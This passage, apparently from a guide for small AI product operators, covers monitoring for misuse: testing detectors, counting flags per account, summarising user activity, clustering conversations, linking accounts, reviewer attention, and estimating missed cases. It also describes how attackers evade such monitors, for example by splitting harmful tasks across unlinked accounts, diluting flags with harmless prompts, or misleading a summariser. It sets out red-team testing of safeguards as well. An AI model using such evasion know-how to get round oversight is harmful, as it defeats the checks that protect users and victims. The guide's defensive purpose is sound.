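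The revised rule catches 39 of the same 40 scams and flags eight innocent cases, counting those marked R. These results overstate the rule's accuracy because the staff revised it to fix errors in the same cases. On 200 new cases, it catches 36 of 40 scams and flags 12 of the 160 innocent ones. That is a recall of 90%, but with only 40 scams the true figure could be anywhere from about 76% to 97%.

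The last test estimates the review workload. The staff run the rule on 5,000 ordinary conversations and get four false flags, a rate of 0.08%. At that rate, the rule would produce 40 false flags a day, which one reviewer can handle, but with so few errors in the sample, the true number could be from about 11 to 102. The operator therefore uses the rule only to flag conversations for the first two weeks, and counts the false flags before letting it block anything. The operator keeps both sets of test cases and reruns them after every change to the policy or the model.

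### What to adopt first

For a team of one to five people, the following order puts the tools that need the least work first.

1. **Before launch**, turn on any filters the model provider offers and write a short list of exact strings to flag. If users can upload images, add matching against known abuse images. If the product could generate sexual content about children, block that from the first day, even at the cost of some wrong refusals.
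2. **In the first month**, run a guard model over the previous day's conversations each night, with one written rule for the most harmful misuse the product makes likely. Add a second rule only when the reviewer can keep up with the first. A team of one can reasonably stop here.
3. **When false flags fill the reviewer's day**, have a general model check the flagged conversations against the same policy. GPT-5.2 cost 95 cents per thousand prompts and responses in BELLS-O, so checking 500 flags would cost about 50 cents a day, or $5 if the conversations were ten times as long. The operator should first test the general model on flags that reviewers have rejected, in case it makes the same mistakes.
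4. **Once a rule has a record on live traffic**, let it block the cases with the highest scores, starting with misuse in which one response does the harm.
5. **With four or five people, including a machine-learning engineer**, consider training a classifier on the cases that reviewers have confirmed, or a probe if the company runs its own model. Before there are several thousand confirmed cases, the engineer's time is probably better spent improving the written rules.

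## Finding misuse spread over many messages and accounts

Most of the detectors described so far judge one message or conversation at a time, and some misuse isn't visible at that scale. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges for messages. To find a case like this, an operator has to look at many messages together, from one or several accounts.

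### Counting flags per account

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent messages and catches half of the harmful ones. An innocent user who sends 200 messages has an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of getting at least one flag, but only about a 0.1% chance of getting three or more. An abuser who sends 20 harmful messages almost always gets three or more.

Now suppose 10,000 people each send 200 messages a month, and ten of them are abusers of this kind. A reviewer who reads every flagged message will read about 2,000 false flags and 100 real ones, which takes 175 hours at five minutes each. A reviewer who checks only accounts with at least three flags will check the ten abusers and about 11 innocent users, which takes seven hours at 20 minutes per account. Precision rises from 5% to nearly 50% with the same detector.

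| User | At least one flag | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, 200 messages | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Innocent, 2,000 messages | 86% | 59% | 32% |
| Innocent novelist, 200 messages, 2% of them wrongly flagged | 98% | 91% | 76% |
| Abuser, 4 harmful messages | 94% | 69% | 31% |
| Abuser, 20 harmful messages | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99.98% |

The rule often misses people who need only a few messages, so the operator still has to act on single flags for the most harmful misuse. The operator also has to account for how much people write, since an innocent user with 2,000 messages has a 32% chance of reaching three flags. Counting only the flags in each user's last 200 messages fixes this, but then an abuser can push old flags out of the count by sending harmless messages.

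Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a way to detect attackers who hide their misuse among harmless prompts. They simulated users with 10 to 400 past prompts, some of whom had split a harmful question into innocent-looking ones. A detector that read only the latest prompts failed when the attacker added enough harmless ones. The researchers therefore kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model judge them together. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random innocent one. With a large model, AUC rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. With a small guard model trained on similar attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Judging a user takes only one extra model call, but adding many harmless prompts still raised the false-positive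 rate considerably for every detector they tried.

### Innocent users who collect flags

The calculation above assumes that false flags fall on innocent users at random. In practice they fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 users are crime novelists and the detector wrongly flags 2% of their messages, while everyone else's rate is slightly lower, so the average is still 0.1%. About 76 novelists now reach three flags in a month, along with six other innocent users. The reviewer gets 92 accounts instead of 21, and only ten belong to abusers. The operator would not have expected this from the detector's average false-positive rate.

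*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found several such groups among users of Anthropic's chatbot. The company's detectors often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a résumé, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details and the company forbids tracking individuals. They also flagged security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

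Security engineers have had the same trouble with Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. According to the blog post *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), they got warnings about "multiple flags" for defensive work such as assessing a known flaw in a software component. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that its systems can mistake such work for misuse and send the requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that API accounts whose activity passes certain thresholds may temporarily lose access to the model during a review. OpenAI offers a trusted-access programme that lets security professionals keep working without interruption.

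When a reviewer finds that a novelist's flags are innocent, a small operator can take the simpler step of ignoring further flags from the rule that raised them on that account for, say, three months. The exemption shouldn't cover other rules, because a novelist could also run a scam. It also helps to count flagged conversations instead of flagged messages, since one long murder scene might produce ten flags.

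### Summarising what each user does

Counting flags works only if the detector flags some of the messages. An agent that clicks a button on a web page might be testing the site or working for a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and no detector can tell which from one click. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described Anthropic's answer to this problem in February 2025. Anthropic had released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it wanted to find harms it hadn't predicted as well as those it had. The method has four steps:

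1. A language model summarises each interaction, meaning one prompt and the response to it. The original can include screenshots and run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language.
2. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the kinds of use and their possible harms.
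3. The instructions for the summaries define several tiers of harm, with examples of each. The model assigns a tier, which determines whether a person should look at the account.
4. The report cites specific interactions as evidence. A reviewer who thinks the report shows a violation reads those, plus a random sample of the user's other prompts.

In a hypothetical click-farm case, an account has 300 interactions, each opening a page and clicking an advertisement. Each summary looks harmless on its own. The report on the user shows 300 ad clicks across 40 unrelated sites, with no bug reports or test results, and cites five of the interactions. The reviewer can confirm the pattern in a few minutes. The random sample helps the reviewer check that the five cited interactions aren't exceptions in an otherwise ordinary account.

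The model can also flag harms that nobody listed, because it is instructed to look for them. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the definitions of harm did not explicitly cover. Excluding the activity of known testers, the worst behaviour that Sumers and colleagues reported was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Anthropic's staff checked the first step by comparing summaries with the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm, and 98% complete enough. If a user had 300 interactions, about 12 of the summaries would be too inaccurate to judge harm, but random mistakes at that rate matter little in a report on all 300. Text written to mislead the summariser would be more dangerous, so Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact instructions secret.

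The evidence for the reports on whole users is weaker. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable but give no figures for precision or recall. Reviewers read a user's prompts only if the report suggested a violation, so they would rarely have found an abuser whose report looked harmless. The method also fails to detect misuse spread thinly over many accounts, since 300 accounts that each click one advertisement would produce 300 reports that look harmless.

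Anthropic has since extended the method, and its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists it as a way to monitor possible cyber misuse as well as computer use. Anthropic uses it alongside real-time classifiers and a team of investigators, who look for unusual spikes in account activity and follow leads from places such as hacker forums.

### Grouping conversations across users

Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024, looks for patterns across users. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, such as the task the user asked for. Software converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and sorts the embeddings into groups. A model then names each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can browse. Clio identified the right broad category 94% of the time in a test on 19,476 artificial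 conversations with known topics.

Anthropic used Clio to find three kinds of coordinated abuse. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but the accounts were automated and working together. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexual role-play. In the third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude. Some of these users varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio still grouped their conversations because it compares meaning.

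A group is only a lead, however, because a thousand students with the same homework would form much the same kind of group as a spam ring. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic doesn't automatically ban anyone based on these groups. Clio also can't find rare misuse, such as one person planning an attack, because it needs many similar conversations to form a group.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it discards groups with few accounts and has a model remove any that contain private information. It turns these protections off for safety investigations because staff need to trace a group back to its accounts. It also limits who can see the results. Even the protected summaries may not be safe to share widely, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from them. An operator that copies the method should restrict access to the summaries as strictly as to the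 conversations.

Clio studies samples of past traffic. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups requests as they arrive. An ordinary detector scores each request, and the system adds it to the group it most resembles. When a group collects enough suspicious requests from different accounts, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. In simulated traffic, the system caught cyberattacks split among accounts about 30% earlier than the ordinary detector did, and about 99% of requests had almost no delay. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same text on several accounts.

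The main experiments had at most 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, while the illustrative operator has about 5,000. The system's advantage shrank as innocent traffic grew, so it would probably be smaller on a real service, where misuse is much rarer.

### Linking accounts, and linking the wrong ones

Accounts that belong to one person or group often share something besides what they write. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that one set of accounts shared payment methods and had identical patterns of traffic with coordinated timing. Anthropic also compared network addresses and the technical data attached to requests. Each of these signals can also connect innocent people:

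| Shared signal | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | One person pays for all the accounts | A parent or employer pays for several people |
| Device or browser | One machine runs them | People share a family or library computer |
| Network address | One connection carries them | People use the same office, university, VPN or mobile network |
| Timing and wording | One script controls them | A class does the same exercise, or a prompt template becomes popular |

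The network address is the riskiest signal to rely on. Giotsas and Fayed, two researchers at the network company Cloudflare, explain in *One IP address, many users* that internet providers often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address because the older kind of address has run out. Customers have no say in this and usually don't know about it. The practice is especially common in Africa and parts of Asia. On average, bots sent 7% of the requests from these shared addresses and 13.1% of those from other addresses, yet websites limited traffic from the shared addresses three times as often. An operator that treats everyone at an address as one abuser will therefore mostly punish innocent people, and disproportionately those in poorer countries.

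Requiring two signals to link accounts produces far fewer false links if the signals are independent. Among 10,000 accounts there are about 50 million pairs. If a signal matches by chance in one pair in 1,000, it creates 50,000 false links. Requiring two such signals reduces that to 50. But students who sign up during the same lesson share both a network and a time, so their signals are not independent. The operator should also avoid chaining links. If A shares a card with B, and B shares a device with C, that is weak evidence that A knows C.

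Several people may be using a single account. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on poxviruses to an account that a reseller was using to relay requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Adding up the flags on such an account combines the behaviour of strangers. Reselling may itself be a reason to close the account.

Careful attackers can leave nothing in their requests that links their accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested ten defences against attackers who spread the parts of a task over unconnected identities. None reliably stopped the attacks while wrongly blocking no more than 1% of innocent requests for the same kind of help. More analysis of the requests can't solve this, because the same requests could equally have come from unrelated people. The operator needs outside evidence of who the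 users are, or must make new accounts more expensive to open.

### A copying campaign with thousands of accounts

The largest published case of coordinated misuse involves *distillation*, training one AI model on another's responses. Companies often legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributed a campaign of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The operators aimed to collect Claude's step-by-step reasoning and use it to train Alibaba's Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

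That is about 860 exchanges per account per day, which a business with a busy coding agent could easily reach. The requests were mostly for ordinary work such as software engineering, with a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. A teacher or a careful programmer might ask for that too. The sign of copying was that thousands of accounts kept sending similar requests. Anthropic's February post on earlier campaigns describes a similar example, in which hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of a harmless-looking prompt for expert data analysis.

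Even Anthropic had difficulty measuring and stopping the Alibaba campaign. In a June letter to two US senators, the company counted 28.8 million exchanges from about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Kundu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). The September total covers a longer and later period, but it may also include traffic that Anthropic had previously missed. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three bought access through the same resellers. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can act against all the accounts together.

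### What a small operator can afford

Counting flags per account needs only a database query, if the operator has kept its detector scores. Checking for shared payment cards is also easy, because many payment processors supply the same code whenever someone uses the same card. One engineer can probably set up both in a few days, and they are the best place for a team of one to start.

Summaries are affordable if the operator chooses which accounts to summarise. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of summarising 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each at $45, at 2024 prices. In the example with the novelists, summarising 92 accounts with 200 messages each would cost about $8 a month. If the summaries let the reviewer dismiss each innocent account in five minutes instead of 20, they save about 20 hours a month. Agents cost much more to monitor this way. At the same prices, just reading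 one interaction of 200,000 tokens would cost 5 cents, and reading 10,000 would cost $500. An operator that summarises only flagged accounts will miss the click farm, which never triggers a flag, so it should also summarise the 20 most active accounts each week.

A small staff can also run a simple version of Clio. Grouping 5,000 conversations would cost about $2.50 and produce around 50 groups, which one person can read in an hour. But a random sample of that size is too small to find most rings. The illustrative operator handles 350,000 conversations a week, so a ring with 1,000 of them would contribute only about 14 to the sample. Sampling only from accounts opened in the past month would make a ring of new accounts much easier to find.

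Live grouping across accounts is probably not worth building if the team has fewer than five people. An engineer has to maintain it, and a small service may not get enough traffic from any one attacker to reveal a pattern. The model provider sees far more traffic and can do this better, as long as the operator sends it hashed user IDs.

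## Making human review effective and measuring what it misses

An operator depends on people to judge flags correctly, however good its detectors are. In the two-detector example, about eight of the 58 flags that reach the reviewer each day are real. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses three of those eight, the operator acts on only about five of the day's ten cases of misuse. The operator therefore needs to know how reliably its staff judge flags and how much misuse never reaches them.

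### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person overseeing an AI system can reduce its risks only under four conditions, which it draws from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science.

| Condition | Meaning | Rule for reviewing flags |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what the system does or what follows from it | The reviewer can pause an account at once, even if a permanent ban needs a second opinion |
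| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation and about what each action would do | The conversation, the account's history and the written policy appear beside the flag |
| Self-control | The person can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | The reviewer works in short blocks, without a quota that forces guesses |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk and gives due weight to other people's interests | Nobody reviews flags against a customer whose business affects their own pay |

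The last condition is hard to meet in a company of five, where the reviewer may also handle sales. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must pick the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. An operator can reduce such conflicts by having someone else decide any case that involves a large customer.

Making reviewers explain their decisions can encourage care, but it can backfire if they have to file a report only when they overrule the machine, because agreeing with it then takes less work. Requiring a one-line reason for every decision avoids this.

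### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched images somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found a similar pattern but explained it differently. Twenty young adults each looked for tools among toys, clothes and other objects in 1,400 images. Ten of them could not change their answers. They missed 10% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed 4% and 10%, a difference small enough to be chance. Many of the misses were therefore hasty key presses by people who had seen the tool. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the same thing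 happened to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. About 1% of all the scans screened then showed cancer, and the 14 radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a single session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work. The session differed from ordinary work in other ways, but lower effort at work probably doesn't explain the gap, since people would presumably try harder for apparently real patients than for an experiment.

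Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other items. The effect was large, but publication bias may have exaggerated it, since smaller studies tended to report bigger effects. It was stronger when people learned after each answer whether they were right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there.

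For someone reviewing flags, the share of cases that contain a target is the detector's precision. The single illustrative detector has a precision of 1.8%, close to the share of targets in the rare condition of these experiments. Using two detectors raises it to 14%, and reviewing only accounts with three flags can raise it to nearly half. Higher precision therefore saves time and probably makes reviewers less likely to dismiss real misuse. The operator in the example would catch 5.7 of the ten daily cases if the reviewer missed 30% of the real flags, and 7.1 if the reviewer missed 12%.

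### Fading attention and trust in the machine

People also get worse at detecting things the longer they watch for them. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace this finding to Mackworth's 1948 laboratory studies, in which people had to notice brief targets. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during half an hour of a monotonous task. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still disagree about its cause.

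Mind wandering may also explain some of the misses in searches for rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it properly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers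 invented the suggestions, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real product performs.

An explanation from the machine doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. It also cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

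### How far the experiments apply to reading text

Two differences suggest that text reviewers would miss less than the classic attention experiments imply. A flagged conversation stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, while the targets in those experiments appeared only briefly. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a case is also unlikely to press the wrong key out of habit. But the radiologists in Evans's study were experts whose images also stayed on the screen, and they still missed 30%.

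There is little direct evidence about text. Experiments with phishing emails could have supplied some, but *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* used equal numbers of real and fake emails. It explains that a realistic mix would have required participants to read far more of them.

Reviewers judging text could also make the opposite error. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments where people sorted items into categories, one at a time and without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include milder examples in it. Reviewing text is more like this task than like searching a picture, and reviewers seldom learn whether they were right. A reviewer who sees almost no real scams might start treating pushy sales letters as scams. An operator should therefore check for both errors rather than assume its reviewers are too lenient.

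Automation bias probably depends on how often the machine is right. A reviewer who sees flags that are 86% false will learn to distrust them, so the greater danger is dismissing a real one. Over-trust is more likely with a language model's report on a user's account, because the report may be right nearly every time and gives fluent reasons. Staff may also assume that an unflagged conversation is harmless. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls this an omission error, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt.

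### Arranging the reviewer's work

The reviewer should read the conversation before seeing the detector's output. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people form their own view first, so that the machine's output doesn't steer what they look for. The screen first shows the conversation, the relevant policy, the age of the account and its earlier flags. The reviewer records a provisional verdict, and only then sees the detector's score and explanation. The operator can also mix some unflagged conversations into the queue without marking them, so that being in the queue doesn't itself suggest misuse.

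Half-hour blocks of reviewing are reasonable, given when attention usually falls. At five minutes a flag, each block covers six flags. Six hours of review takes 12 blocks, and ten-minute breaks between them bring the day to just under eight hours. Nobody has shown that this schedule is the best one for reading text, so the operator should compare mistakes made early and late in a block and adjust the schedule. Other work can replace some of the breaks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects attention with stimulating tasks and some freedom in how to do them, and helping to rewrite the detection rules gives a reviewer both.

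An undo button is worth having when staff judge images in a few seconds, since participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment made most of their corrections after missing a target. For cases that take longer to review, the reviewer can keep a short list of those they doubt they should have dismissed and reread them the next morning.

A second reviewer should assess severe cases without seeing the first verdict, because reviewers can disagree even when they have detailed instructions. In *LionGuard* (2024), crowdsourced labellers with such instructions agreed unanimously on whether a text was toxic only 67.3% of the time. Trained staff may agree more often. If two reviewers keep disagreeing about the same kind of case, the written policy probably needs revising.

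Adding reviewers helps only if the operator combines their verdicts sensibly. If three reviewers each independently miss 30% of real cases, a majority vote misses 22%. But if each misses 60%, the majority vote misses 65%, which is worse than one reviewer alone. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found in practice that pooling more judgments generally reduced misses, except in a condition where only 10% of items were positive and individuals already missed over half of the positives.

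For severe misuse, an operator can keep a case open if either of two reviewers thinks it is real. If each reviewer misses 30% of real cases and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 9%. But if each wrongly confirms 5% of innocent cases, together they keep almost 10% of those open, so a permanent ban should need both to agree. Double reading may also help with people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced this effect in some visual search experiments but not in others.

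A second opinion also exposes a second person to the material, which matters when it shows abuse or extreme violence. Reviewers should be able to read a text description first, then see images small, blurred and in greyscale until they need more detail. Hashing confirmed images spares staff from seeing the same ones again. The operator should spread this work over several people, let anyone pass on a case without giving a reason, and pay for counselling. Exhaustion can also reduce accuracy, since Sterz and colleagues list it as undermining a reviewer's understanding, self-control and intentions. A team of one should arrange outside help before launching a product that can generate images of abuse or extreme violence.

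### Planting known cases in the queue

An operator can measure its reviewers' mistakes by adding cases whose correct answers it already knows. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns and explosives into scans of real bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. Evans and colleagues suggested that their method of using fictitious patients and real scans could become a routine quality check.

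Suppose a colleague plants three cases of misuse among the 58 flags each day. Reviewing these three takes 15 minutes a day, and after 20 working days the reviewer has seen 60 planted cases. If the reviewer catches 48, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 88%. The colleague should also plant innocent cases that resemble misuse, such as a scam letter written for a novel, to find out whether the reviewer has become too strict.

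Planted cases can also reduce misses, but this seems to require many more planted cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms.

Becker and colleagues spread the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, which appeared in 10% of the ordinary images. Adding 50 test images to 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the ordinary targets, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. When students got the test images one at a time, every test image contained a T, so the share of images with a target rose from 10% to 25%. Three planted cases a day would raise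 the share of flags that show misuse only from 14% to 18%, so the operator would probably see a smaller improvement.

The test cases also have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, each letter became easier to find in proportion to how often it appeared in the test images. Planting only lottery scams may therefore do little to help reviewers recognise romance scams. It would be sensible to base the cases on confirmed misuse from the past few months, with names and wording changed.

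A planted case needs a believable account history, or the reviewer will learn to recognise it. The software should reveal the test when the reviewer confirms the case, before anyone suspends an account or calls the police. No test should contain real child abuse imagery, which is illegal to possess in most countries.

### Estimating misuse that nobody flagged

Planted cases measure only what happens after a flag. To estimate what the detectors miss, the operator has to look at conversations they didn't flag, most obviously by reading a random sample. If staff read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no misuse, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the misuse rate among unflagged conversations, at 95% confidence. At 50,000 conversations a day, that still allows up to 50 missed cases a day. The reading takes 250 hours at five minutes each, about 42 full days for one reviewer.

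In the running example, the first detector misses one case a day, or about 1 in 50,000 conversations. A sample of 3,000 has only a 6% chance of containing a missed case. If the detector missed 20 a day, the sample would still contain none 30% of the time. A sample with no missed cases therefore can't distinguish a good detector from one that misses most of the misuse.

The reader may also overlook a case that is in the sample. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of searches to show that people are especially likely to miss extremely rare items. Staff can correct for this by planting known cases in the sample and measuring how many the reader catches. If the reader catches 70% of them, the upper limit rises from 50 missed cases a day to about 71.

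Sampling by detector score uses the reading time better. Misuse that narrowly escaped a flag usually scores higher than ordinary conversation, so the operator divides the unflagged conversations into bands by score and reads more from the highest band. It then estimates the missed cases in each band:

missed cases in band = conversations in band × (misuse found ÷ conversations read)

Adding the bands gives the total, and the formula corrects for having read more from some bands than from others. Suppose the detector misses 20 cases a day, of which 15 are in the top 1% of unflagged scores. Staff read 600 conversations over a month, which takes 50 hours:

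| Score band | Conversations per day | Read | Misuse found | Estimated missed cases per day | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 500 | 300 | 9 | 15 | 7 to 28 |
| Next 9% | 4,500 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 68 |
| Bottom 90% | 45,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1,350 |

Reviewing a random sample of 3,000 conversations would take 250 hours and should find about one case. Sampling by score finds nine in 50 hours, which is enough to show that the threshold is too high and lets the engineer see what the detector is missing. A small team could skip the lower bands at first and read six conversations a day from the top one. This would take half an hour a day and produce the same 300 in ten weeks.

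However, the method reveals little about how much misuse the lower bands contain. Reviewers could find no misuse in a sample of 100 conversations from the bottom band even if the detector were missing more than a thousand cases a day there. A new kind of misuse would also fall into that band if the detector didn't recognise it at all. Scoring the same conversations with a different type of detector may give some of the missed cases high scores.

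*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) simulated a similar approach on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, sorting them into bins with a classifier trained on 100,000 other comments. People had labelled 5.9% of the comments toxic, about 150 times the rate of missed misuse in the example (20 in 50,000), so the results don't show how well the method works when misuse is very rare.

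Outside complaints are another way to check the detector, because they don't depend on it. If victims and other companies report 20 cases that prove real, and the detector had already flagged 12, it caught 60% of them. With only 20 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Complaints also overrepresent misuse that a victim notices, so they are little help in measuring how often the detector misses someone quietly writing malware. Appeals can reveal wrongful bans, but not missed misuse.

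Reading sampled conversations is an exception to the rule that staff open a conversation only after a flag or a complaint. The operator should remove names and contact details before anyone reads the sample, record each access in the usual log, and tell users that staff read a small sample of conversations.

### Misusing the product on purpose

Operators can use test accounts to check the whole process, from the first message to the reviewer's decision. Suppose a colleague who didn't write the detection rules makes 30 attempts at misuse over three months without telling the reviewer when. The detector flags 18, and the reviewer confirms 15 of those, so the operator catches half the attempts. The detector missed 12 and the reviewer dismissed 3, so the operator should improve the detector before training the reviewer.

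*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a more thorough version for developers of advanced models. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team (people paid to get round the safeguards) tries to get the model to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each tester gets through and how long it takes. Because bans would keep interrupting the test, the developer only tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. To determine the size of the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account.

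A small operator can use the same calculation. If a tester gets 20 scam letters in five hours and would have lost three accounts, each taking 40 minutes to replace, the total is seven hours, or 21 minutes per letter. The operator can compare that with how long a scammer would need to get a similar letter elsewhere. If a free model produces one in a minute, the operator's safeguards are probably sending scammers to other tools but may not be preventing many scams. Clymer and colleagues build a quantitative model of this comparison, but it depends on expert estimates of how much effort criminals will put in, which few small operators could obtain.

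The result also depends on who does the testing. Clymer and colleagues require testers who are more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, and who have comparable resources and good incentives. Two employees testing for an afternoon may not meet that standard. Paying outsiders for each new way they find to evade the detector brings in people with different ideas, and a small operator can start with a modest reward and a short list of permitted tests. The operator should warn its model provider first, because the tests will look like real misuse. Generating sexual images of children can be a crime even in a test, so nobody should attempt it without legal authority.

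### How long misuse lasts before anyone acts

For each confirmed case, the operator should record the times of the first harmful message, the first flag, the start of the review and the action taken. Suppose a scammer starts on 1 March, the detector flags the account on 15 March, and a reviewer suspends it on 16 March. Hiring another reviewer would have saved at most a day, whereas a better detector could have saved two weeks. If the detector had flagged the account on 1 March but nobody had reviewed it until 15 March, another reviewer could have saved two weeks and a better detector at most a day.

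An average can hide the worst cases. If nine accounts last one day before the team acts and a tenth lasts 21, the average is three days and the median is one. A small team has few enough cases that it can list the slowest each month and look for the cause. It should also count the harmful messages sent before it acted, since a script can do more damage in an hour than a person does in a week.

These times cover only the misuse that the operator eventually discovered, so they make monitoring look faster than it is. Starting some of the test accounts on a Friday evening helps correct this. If nobody has acted on an attempt after 30 days, the operator should record it as unresolved instead of leaving it out of the figures.

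### Official guidance on evaluating safeguards

Most official guidance is for companies that build the most advanced models. Rao and colleagues' workshop attendees complained of having no standards against which to judge monitoring after release. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps that a small operator can adapt. For the writing assistant, they might look like this:

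| Step | Entry for the writing assistant |
|---|---|
| State the requirement | A person with no technical skill can't use the product to send advance-fee scams for more than two days |
| List the safeguards | Refusals, two detectors, email verification, human review and a monthly update of the rules |
| Document the evidence | Results from planted cases, score-based samples and test accounts, including some run by outsiders |
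| Plan regular reassessment | Repeat the tests every three months and after any change of model |
| Decide whether the evidence is enough | A founder compares the results with the requirement and signs a one-page explanation |

The first step is important because a requirement such as "prevent fraud" is too vague to test. The institute also recommends using third parties to gather or assess the evidence, and repeating the assessment because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that once worked. Rao and colleagues quote an attendee who said that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events."

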